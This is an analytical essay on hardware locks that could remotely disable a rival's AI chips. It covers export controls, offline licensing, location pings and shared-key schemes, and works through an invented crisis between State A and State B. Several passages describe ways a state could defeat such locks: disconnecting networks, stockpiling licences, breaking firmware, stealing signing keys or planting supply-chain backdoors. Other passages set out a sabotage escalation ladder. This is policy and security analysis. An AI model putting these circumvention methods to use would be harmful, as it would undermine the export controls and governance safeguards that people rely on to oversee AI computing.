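# Remote disabling of a rival's AI chips in a crisis: whether a state would do it and how it could escalate

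## What it would mean to switch off another country's AI chips

Remote disabling of AI chips means stopping another party's AI processors from a distance, without seizing or destroying them. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and sell them widely, so a lock inside those chips could let the US government, or a company acting on its orders, shut down part of a rival's AI computing in a crisis. Researchers have proposed designs for such a lock, but nobody has publicly shown that the AI chips of Nvidia, the largest designer, contain one. Chinese officials have said they suspect that Nvidia's chips already do, which the company denies. Much of the dispute is about what would happen if such a lock were used.

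### What the chips do and who supplies them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for drawing images that turned out to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data, and the biggest training runs use thousands of accelerators wired together. Running the finished model also takes chips, for as long as people use it. A trained model is a file, so a country that lost its chips would still have its models, but much less hardware to run them on.

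Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that hardware is the input to AI that governments can most easily control. Chips are physical objects that a seller can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Large clusters of chips also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The supply chain is narrow, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

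American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts US firms' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounted for 67 per cent, Google for 18 and Amazon for 11, while Huawei of China had a small but growing share. These shares are based on who designed the chips and include those in American data centres, so they don't measure how much of China's own computing runs on American hardware. A country that wants to replace American chips with its own also needs factories, but the United States, Europe and Japan create 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

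### What export controls restrict

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though the rules have changed direction more than once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, now regulates direct sales under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications to sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, with a presumption that it will refuse applications for anything stronger. Among other conditions for approval, shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number that American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

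Congress wants to go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200s it had permission to sell.

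A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in, say, Malaysia. Controls on physical exports did not cover renting, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes years of complaints in Congress about this gap. A rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold works out at about 570 chips of the most powerful kind that the January rule lets officials consider. The new rule also adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,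 because buyers there might pass the chips on.

All of these controls apply to transactions, so a chip that has crossed the border, lawfully or not, keeps working. A lock would disable chips that the rival already has. The better export controls keep American chips out of a country, the fewer chips a lock could disable there.

### Three ways to disable a chip

People use the phrase *kill switch* for any built-in feature that lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. The phrase covers two mechanisms that work very differently in a crisis. A government also has a way to cut off a rival's computing without a kill switch.

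A **stop command** is a signal that makes a chip stop running. The signal has to reach the chip, usually over a network connection, and the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware) has to act on it. If the signal never arrives, the chip keeps running, so the obvious first defence for an owner who fears a stop command is to disconnect the data centre from outside networks.

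In a **licence lapse**, a chip stops working by default when the digital permission it needs runs out and nobody renews it. Under offline licensing, a chip does a fixed amount of work for each signed licence, then stops or slows until it receives another. The owner can bring in the new licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection, and disconnecting it doesn't prevent a lapse. Withholding a new licence has no effect until the chip has used up its current one, which might take three weeks. (This licence is a piece of code, unlike an export licence, which is a government's permit to ship goods.) A rough parallel already exists in software keys, the codes that let a customer use a product such as a software tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on certain software keys in a 2024 rule. A customer whose key expires, and who cannot lawfully get another,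 is in much the same position as the owner of a chip whose licence has lapsed.

**Withdrawal of service** means that a supplier ends updates, repairs, software access or cloud access but leaves the chip itself untouched. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, while a chip that gets no more updates may run well for months or years. This is the one method that governments can use today. Under the November rule, data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain an export licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. If the data centres do not get licences and comply with the rule, their Chinese customers will lose the computing even though the chips still work. Another of the three bills would require firms such as ASML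 of the Netherlands to obtain US permission before they service restricted chipmaking machines in China.

### Location verification is something else

Much of the current argument in Washington is about location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is but does not by itself disable it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a system of "pings", with physical inspections to follow up on the results. In a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal can travel at most about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This gives only a rough location, but it may be enough to show that a chip sold to one country is now in another.

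CSET's researchers call the diversion of chips to China indisputable, though nobody knows its volume. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but think the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require a tracking mechanism of this kind. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that gives the purpose as verifying whether a chip "has been illegally diverted". But buyers understandably confuse location checks with remote disabling, because an engineer could make the renewal of a chip's licence depend on a location check, so that a chip in the wrong place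 would stop working.

### Who would hold the keys

A lock of either kind relies on a digital signature, a code that only the owner of a secret key can produce and that the chip can check. The key holder is the company, government or group of governments whose signature the locked chip requires. The chip's designer is the most natural key holder, because chip companies already sign the firmware their products run. A government would then have to order or persuade the company to use the lock. The government could instead hold the key itself, which would save time in a crisis but would make it clear to foreign buyers that the government controlled the lock.

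The remaining possibility is a shared key. Sastry and colleagues list "multiparty control" among their ideas for enforcement, as a way to prevent risky training runs, and the same arrangement could govern a lock. Its effect would depend largely on whether the chips run or stop by default. Suppose five governments share a key and all five must sign. If their signatures are needed to send a stop command, any one of them can keep the chips running by refusing. But if the chips stop unless all five sign a licence renewal, each government can shut them down alone, so the shared key may be less of a safeguard than it sounds.

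### What exists in December 2026

Hardware locks for AI are still proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and put hardware-enabled enforcement among those that do not yet exist "at governance grade", meaning reliable enough for a regulator or a treaty partner. The proposals include thousands of off-switches spread across a single chip, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine offline licensing with caps on computation and a register of chips. They are mostly meant for regulation or arms-control treaties, not for coercing a rival. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. On those figures, a programme that began now would become useful to a government between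 about 2032 and the end of 2034.

Existing tools mostly monitor chips. Nvidia's H100 chips have counters, added for debugging, that record how many operations they perform. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the aim is to combat smuggling and diversion (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This monitoring can alert Nvidia to a problem but does not lock the chips.

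China suspects that Nvidia's AI chips contain a backdoor, a hidden or undocumented means of access that the device's owner does not control. Nobody has published evidence of one that could stop the chips. That is only partly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would leave no public trace until someone found or used it. But Chinese engineers have had access to the chips and strong reasons to look for one.

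### An invented crisis

The following example is invented, and the argument uses it throughout. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real country's position.

In a hypothetical case, State A and its rival, State B, are in a crisis over a naval blockade. A holds the keys to a family of locked AI chips. B uses 100 units of AI computing: 40 from A's locked chips in data centres on B's soil, 20 from chips that B's companies rent abroad, and 40 from chips that A cannot disable remotely, such as B's own designs and older imports with no lock. Each licence on the locked chips lasts 30 days.

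A stop command that reached every locked chip would remove 40 units at once. Letting the licences lapse would remove the same 40 more slowly. If the licences expire evenly across the month, B loses about 1.3 units a day and is down 20 by the fifteenth day. If they all expire on the same date, B loses nothing until then and all 40 at that point. A can cut off the 20 rented units only by withdrawing service, which requires the cooperation of the foreign data centres or their governments. Even if every step succeeds, B keeps 40 units.

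Supporters and opponents of locks disagree about nearly everything that comes next. They disagree about whether the lock would hold when the chips are in B's buildings and B's best engineers are working on them. They also disagree about whether A's leaders would use it, what they would gain that the blockade or ordinary sanctions could not give them, and whether they could use it again after B had seen it work once. It is also disputed whether stopping a computer from abroad counts as an attack, which might entitle B to strike back, and how B would respond if its leaders could not tell whether the shutdown was A's whole plan or only the start of it.

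## How a chip could be made to stop, and how well the lock would hold

Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a government can't reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places if the owner has shielded them and kept them off the internet. The most detailed designs therefore make the chip stop when its licence lapses, which the owner can't avoid by hiding it.

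### Offline licensing step by step

In outline, Petrie's design works like this:

1. The chip produces a random number 128 bits long, and the owner passes it to the key holder.
2. If the key holder approves, it uses its secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, and sends the licence back.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so the owner gains nothing by reading it.
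4. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. At zero it stops until the owner brings another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence, because each licence is valid only for the number it was issued to answer. The exchange also works for isolated chips, since physical delivery can replace a connection, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. The outgoing random numbers total about 10 kilobytes, which is easy to carry, but the operator of an isolated data centre may not want to let any data out.

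How long a licence lasts depends partly on what the chip counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several options, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, electricity, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). An earlier design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Under this system, a "30-day licence" would allow the number of cycles a chip runs in 30 days at full speed. An owner could make it last 60 days by halving the clock speed, but the chip would do no more work in total.

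In the 2025 design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a blackout hit one of State B's data centres during the crisis, the chips there would be locked when the power came back, even if B had just renewed their licences.

### Where to put the lock

The quickest option is to put the lock in firmware, which a manufacturer can change with an update. Petrie's 2024 design does this and needs three security features. Firmware verification checks at each startup that the manufacturer signed the chip's firmware, so the owner can't substitute a version without the lock. Rollback protection, which relies on a counter that can only go up, prevents the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that lacks the lock. Secure memory holds a record of used licences that the owner can't erase. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip has all three, though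 it doesn't reveal how much of the secure memory is free.

With that record in place, the chip doesn't need to produce a random number. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many cycles it allows. The chip accepts only serial numbers higher than the last one it used. Petrie keeps the random number as a fallback for chips without suitable memory. The serial-number design matters in a crisis because an owner can collect licences in advance and store them.

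The memory also limits how quickly a government could cut off the chips. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording licences. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits can take one licence a month for five years. If licences expired daily, so that the government could stop the chips within a day, the bits would run out in two months.

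In 2024, Petrie thought that a rough version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that chips could have the lock within a year. In May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* still described offline licensing as missing from current hardware.

A lock could slow a chip drastically instead of stopping it. In 2024, according to Ansari, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. State B's 40 units of locked computing would shrink to 0.4, so the chips would still run but be useless for serious AI work. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a product that let customers buy licences to unlock features already present in their processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*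 reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, after complaints that buyers were in effect paying twice for the same silicon. Intel only had to stop ordinary customers from using features they hadn't paid for, which is much easier than holding off a hostile state.

The key holder could also slow a rival's chips by degrees instead of stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting those resources to an eighth of their normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent and required negligible extra circuitry. Shrinking the chip's main shared cache badly slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt but barely affected the stage in which it writes the answer, while making the cache respond more slowly did the reverse. A government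 could therefore, in principle, slow some of a rival's AI work more than the rest. But Ma and Forzani designed the method to restrain misbehaving AI models, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which State B would try to do. If the order to slow down came from outside, B could also try to block it, as it could a stop command.

The embedded off-switch is the most ambitious of these designs. A firmware lock can fail at a single point, so Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block runs its own licence check and controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without a valid licence, the block stops performing that operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million,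 or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough for each block once a designer adds protection against known physical attacks. Even if the blocks were three times as big, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so space is a minor objection. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into an already crowded layout would be harder, and a flaw in the blocks could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

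Petrie argues that this redundancy reverses the usual odds in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. The attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the chip itself. This argument is persuasive against someone who attacks the blocks one at a time, but less so if all the blocks share a flaw, since one discovery would then defeat them all. To address this, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none.

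### How far along the designs are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing both get "requires R&D", the second-lowest rating, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Remote disablement gets the same rating for its engineering but "speculative" for its politics, because countries that import chips would object to giving another state that power.

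Ansari gives cryptographic licensing a more encouraging rating, "near-term", if it builds on security hardware that commercial chips already have, such as the H100's factory-set keys and signed firmware. The rating drops back to "requires R&D" if the lock has to withstand a state that physically holds the chips. So a lock for cooperative customers may be fairly close, but one that would work on State B still needs research.

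The development estimate of 18 months to four years that Ansari cites comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS considered most of the licensing machinery a moderate extension of what chips already had, and resistance to physical tampering the main technical challenge. Its estimate assumes serious work by leading chip firms. In July 2026, two and a half years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gave the same estimate for tamper resistance against states, which doesn't suggest the firms have made much progress. Once developed, the new chips would need another four years to spread.

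CNAS proposed starting with firmware licences on exports to places where smuggling is a particular risk, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. That would bring a lock into use sooner, but the early versions would be the least likely to work against a rival state.

### Why chips already sold mostly escape

A manufacturer has to build a hardware lock into the chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* explains that nobody can add offline licensing to an existing chip unless it already has certain firmware, so many of the chips now in use will never be subject to such licensing.

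Firmware updates offer a partial way round this, but the owner has to install them. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or that easier export approval for future purchases, or a warranty, could depend on it. Such pressure can work on customers who want to keep buying. Nvidia, for example, recently ordered cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips and had until then been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. But a state data centre that bought its chips from smugglers has no warranty to lose, and if its engineers never install the locked firmware, the old version keeps working. A firmware lock would therefore tend to reach friendly customers' chips but not the rival's.

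The share of State B's chips that A could disable would grow slowly as B bought new ones. Suppose that none of B's 40 units had a lock at the start, and that B replaced a quarter of them each year with locked chips. A could disable 10 units after one year and all 40 after four. The share would grow faster if B were also adding computing power quickly. Petrie cites work by Luke Emberson and David Owen finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. At that pace, today's chips would make up a quarter of the total in 20 months. But that is a worldwide figure, and a rival under export controls can't buy so freely. If it suspected a lock, it might also prefer to keep its old chips running.

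### How fast State B's chips would go dark

Suppose again that all 40 units have a lock and that the expiry dates of their 30-day licences are spread evenly. If B has no spare licences, half the chips will have stopped working after 15 days and all of them after 30.

The average chip has 15 days left when A stops signing, which gives B 600 unit-days of work (40 units times 15 days) before everything stops. B can spread the work over a longer period by slowing the chips down, or use the remaining time for its most urgent jobs.

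Stored licences would change this a great deal. If B had one unused 30-day licence for every chip, it would lose nothing in the first month. Half the chips would have stopped after 45 days and all of them after 60, and B would have 1,800 unit-days of work left instead of 600. Each further licence stored per chip would add another 30 days. Petrie anticipates this stockpiling and suggests that key holders issue new licences only to chips that can prove they have used their old ones. But the same design lets chips hold several licences at once so that honest owners don't suffer interruptions. To limit stockpiling, a key holder would have to accept a greater risk of those interruptions long before any crisis.

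Random-number licences are harder to hoard because each one is issued for a number the chip has just produced. An owner could still build up a large allowance inside the chip by renewing early and often, but the key holder would see those requests and could refuse them, and a power cut would erase it.

A stop command either stops a chip immediately or has no effect on it. If B has already disconnected the data centres that house 30 of its 40 locked units, the command stops the other 10, and the 30 keep running indefinitely. The table shows how many locked units would still be working in each case, if B runs them at full speed and finds no way round the lock.

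| What A does | Just after A acts | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops renewing; B has no stored licences | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops renewing; B has one stored licence per chip | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Sends a stop command that reaches every chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a stop command after B has disconnected three-quarters of its chips | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

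A could stop the chips sooner by issuing shorter licences. If A stopped renewing daily licences, every chip would stop within a day, but every customer would also be a day away from a shutdown whenever a cable broke or a licence server failed. Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore communications or deliver new licences by hand. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the slower example of a chip that must install approved firmware every three months or stop. On that schedule, half of B's chips would still be running after six weeks.

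### Whether the lock would hold against a state

All the figures above assume that B can't break the lock, but B would have several advantages if it tried. The chips are in its buildings, and it can disconnect them from every network, so nobody outside can see what its engineers are doing. The engineers can ruin any number of spare chips while they learn, and they can start years before a crisis and practise until something works.

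The protections on today's chips were not designed for this situation. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly been built to protect users from outsiders, whereas a lock has to withstand the user. CNAS says that commercial versions of the technology are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. FIPS 140-3, a standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, offers a foundation for tamper resistance, but *AI Security Priorities* says the standard was not written with states explicitly in mind as adversaries.

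B has no easy way to go from unlocking one chip to unlocking many. Ansari accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could open up and alter individual chips, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. Large AI systems use thousands of chips, so unlocking a handful would be of little use to B. To unlock enough of them, B would need a weakness that all the chips share, such as a mistake in the firmware or in the design of the lock. Ansari worries more about the supply chain, where someone could plant a weakness during design or manufacture that would then appear in an entire production run.

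Petrie and colleagues would make physical attacks harder by sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that polices it. If sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip. Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for more than 20 years, but AI chips give off far more heat, which the enclosure would have to let out. Petrie and colleagues say it is unclear whether states can already defeat the best enclosures, or what that would cost per chip.

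Many of these proposals don't depend on perfect resistance to tampering. Ansari argues for a standard closer to nuclear inspection, in which an attack on the chips leaves traces that an inspector can later find. This makes sense for a treaty, because a government that wants to stay in it has reason to fear exposure. Such traces would do little for A in a confrontation over a blockade, because B's leaders would not mind A knowing that they had broken the lock and would be very unlikely to let A's inspectors in. Evidence of tampering could still hinder B in the years before a crisis, if A had inspectors in B's data centres then and B wanted to keep its preparations secret.

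A should probably expect a firmware lock to fail against a determined major power, given enough time. Embedded blocks look much harder to defeat in bulk, but there is no working prototype, so nobody has been able to test them against a serious attacker. Better engineering also can't fully assure A that the lock still works, because B would have every reason to hide a way around it. A might find out only when it stopped signing licences and B's chips kept running.

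### If someone else gets the keys

B might not need to break the lock if it could steal a signing key. The key that signs licences would be the most useful to B, which could then issue unlimited valid licences and keep every chip that accepts them running. That key would not let anyone shut chips down, but a key that signs stop commands would be far more dangerous, because a criminal group or a disgruntled employee could use it to stop every connected chip that obeys it, including those of A's own companies and allies.

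The chip manufacturer's firmware key may be the most valuable, since anyone who holds it can make altered firmware look genuine, whether the alteration removes the lock or adds a new way to stop the chip. Petrie notes that nobody has to steal the key. An employee could slip a backdoor into an official release, which the company would then sign as usual.

Losing a key can do as much damage as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licence key, nobody could issue new licences, and Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled. To prevent this, Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in different places, inside specialised secure hardware. Petrie also proposes shared control, so that no thief or insider can sign a licence alone, and separate keys for separate batches of chips.

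Recovering from the theft of a key would be difficult. The embedded design wires the public key into the chip, so A can't replace it once the chip has left the factory. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new public key, but an owner benefiting from the stolen key would have no reason to install it. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage. If B's 40 units came from eight equal batches, one stolen key would free five units, rather than the 40 it would free if they all shared a single key.

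## The case for building locks into AI chips

Supporters of locks know that a determined state might break one or steal its key, but they want locks anyway, for different reasons. Some want them for enforcement, so that smuggled chips are useless to whoever ends up with them. Others want leverage in a crisis, and see a lock as a way to stop a rival's AI work without bombing anything. A third group wants several governments to share the keys, so that the lock could enforce a treaty or a pause in AI development. People often treat these arguments as one because the same circuit could serve all three purposes, but each purpose places different requirements on the lock.

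### Making smuggled chips useless

A smuggled chip works as well as a lawful one. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who had designed chips, planned a bill to change that, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The bill would give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules, one requiring companies to track chips after sale and the other preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

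Foster's stated reason was smuggling, which he said was already happening on a large scale. He feared that China's military would use large arrays of smuggled chips to design weapons. He did not propose switching off chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully.

Preventing a chip from starting is technically harder than finding out where it is, and Congress has focused on location. Ten days after Foster described the plan, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Newsroom America reports that Foster, a cosponsor, now says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the act's tracking measures. Even if Nvidia can do that, it may not be able to build a reliable lock.

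In January 2024, the think tank CNAS published a fuller version of the disabling idea, which it called an operating licence. A security module on each chip would stop it from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Either could deny renewal if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export controls or the user refused a legally required check. CNAS explicitly rejected secret monitoring and backdoors.

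*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that a check on a chip cannot force anyone to obey a rule, or even to answer the check. It works only if the owner fears the consequences, such as sanctions or a ban on further sales, and the people most likely to misuse chips tend to fear these least. Unlike tracking, a lock that requires an operating licence soon disables the chip if its owner stops responding.

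Suppose a smuggled chip would normally be useful for four years, but arrives with a 30-day licence that the buyer can't renew. The buyer gets about 2 per cent of the chip's working life and presumably won't pay much for it. The lock works even if nobody finds the chip, and smuggling would become much less profitable even if the lock failed on one chip in ten.

A lock is less effective against a smuggler who looks like an honest customer. A front company could buy chips lawfully, move them to China and keep requesting renewals as if the chips had never left. The key holder would keep signing the renewals until it learned of the move, so catching this kind of fraud still requires tracking or inspections.

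CNAS also argued that locks could allow the United States to sell more chips. Because officials can't control a chip after export, they have to restrict sales broadly, which reduces American companies' sales, alienates partner countries and encourages foreign buyers to find other suppliers. If officials could disable a chip that reached the wrong user, they could restrict particular users instead of whole countries. To encourage companies to develop the security features, CNAS suggested promising them future access to export markets, including easier approval of sales to lower-risk customers in China. That would give the companies a reason to pay for the research themselves. But the promise is worth little to them if foreign customers refuse to buy chips with locks.

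### Stopping a rival without bombing it

One argument for locks is that they would give a state a less destructive form of leverage in a crisis. If State A decided that it had to halt State B's AI work, it could bomb the data centres, attack their power supply, or stop renewing the chips' licences. Letting the licences lapse would kill nobody directly and leave the buildings standing. State A could also reverse it by signing new licences, provided the chips had not been damaged in the meantime.

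Being able to restore the chips would be useful in a negotiation. In the blockade example, B's losses would mount as its licences ran out, and A could offer to restore every chip in return for a deal. A would have nothing comparable to offer if it had destroyed the data centres. Supporters therefore regard a lock as milder than an air strike, though B's leaders may not see it that way.

The best-known theory of why one state might disable another's AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled on nuclear deterrence. The theory concerns a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that raced ahead might lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals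 would be in danger either way, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage would be much easier than defence. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Putting one underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance has less reason to attempt one, and this is how MAIM is supposed to deter. The paper sets out an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

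1. **Espionage:** intelligence agencies read AI developers' messages and get into their devices and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage:** agents steal a trained model, quietly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt sabotage:** hackers visibly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. **Physical attack:** armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
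5. **Broader hostilities:** the attacker hits many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

The paper recommends that rival powers make this ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that states improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to resort to missiles.

**Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose that one superpower use built-in kill switches against another.** None of the rungs on their escalation ladder involves a lock in the chip. Their paper mentions "joint off-switches" once, as a way for several states to disable AI together, but doesn't describe how they would work. A separate chapter, about keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, does propose chips that disable themselves unless their licences are regularly renewed, and compares them to iPhones that can be deactivated after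 a theft. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

Using MAIM to justify a kill switch is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a lock would give governments another way to stop an AI project without explosives. But the theory assumes that each superpower can disable the other's AI. If only A held the key to the lock, B would have to find some other way of hitting back.

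The two ideas also differ in what they would target. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that just run consumer services. A could, in principle, refuse licences only to the chips in a threatening project, but it would have to know which chips were in which building, and B could move them. MAIM is also a response to a bid for dominance through AI, so someone could accept it and still think it wrong to switch off B's chips in a dispute over a naval blockade.

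Aarne and Petrie come closer to proposing a lock as leverage between great powers. Among several ways to preserve the balance of power, they suggest giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the other blocs' AI computing through operating licences. They don't expect the blocs to do this regularly, but the threat would let a state that was falling behind put some pressure on the leader to slow down or share its technology. They call this a variant of MAIM that is less explosive, "both literally and figuratively".

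Unlike a lock that only A controls, this arrangement would be agreed by both sides in advance, and each could switch off the other's chips. It would help the weaker side more. If the United States and China adopted it today, the United States would give China a switch over American data centres to get one over China's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most such guarantees are a lot to ask, because the leading state has to give up much of its advantage.

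### Sharing the keys

Few governments would willingly depend on chips that a rival could turn off. Supporters of shared control therefore want a group of governments to control the chips jointly, so that no member could change the rules alone. The most developed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), uses the sealed enclosure and second processor that Petrie and colleagues described in 2024. The second processor would check that the AI chip's work complies with an agreed set of rules.

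David Dalrymple, a researcher known as "davidad", had the original idea of chips that would enforce rules many countries had agreed on, without reporting to any authority or revealing who owned them. The rules would also limit what future rules could do, so that governments couldn't later use the system for surveillance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that its authors came to think key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in early versions.

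*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design in which a chip accepts new rules only if enough members of a pre-specified group have authorised them. For example, the chip could hold a public key for each government and count the valid signatures on an update, so no government would have to show its secret key to another.

Licences could work the same way, and the number of signatures needed would determine who could shut the chips down. If *n* governments hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures, the chips stop when *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse to sign. The table applies this to a group of five that includes both State A and State B.

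| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a chip | What A could do to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Stop B's chips alone, though B could do the same to A |
| 3 | 3 | Stop B's chips if two other governments also refused |
| 1 | 5 | Nothing, because B could sign its own renewals |

Aarne and Petrie's basic design for shared keys prevents one government from holding the others to ransom by refusing to renew the chips' rules. All the key holders must approve a change to the rules, and each version expires after, say, three months. If they can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one. A single government can therefore block new rules but can't shut down the chips. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

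If renewal is made easier, so that one signature is enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three key holders, two could threaten to withhold renewal unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie would also have chips prove which version they are running. They suggest special signing devices that could not approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

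Another objection, only partly fair, is that nobody has designed such a key system in detail. Aarne and Petrie specify who would sign, when approval would expire and what would happen if the governments disagreed. But they offer only voting rules and some engineering ideas, and a government would want much more before it trusted its data centres to the system.

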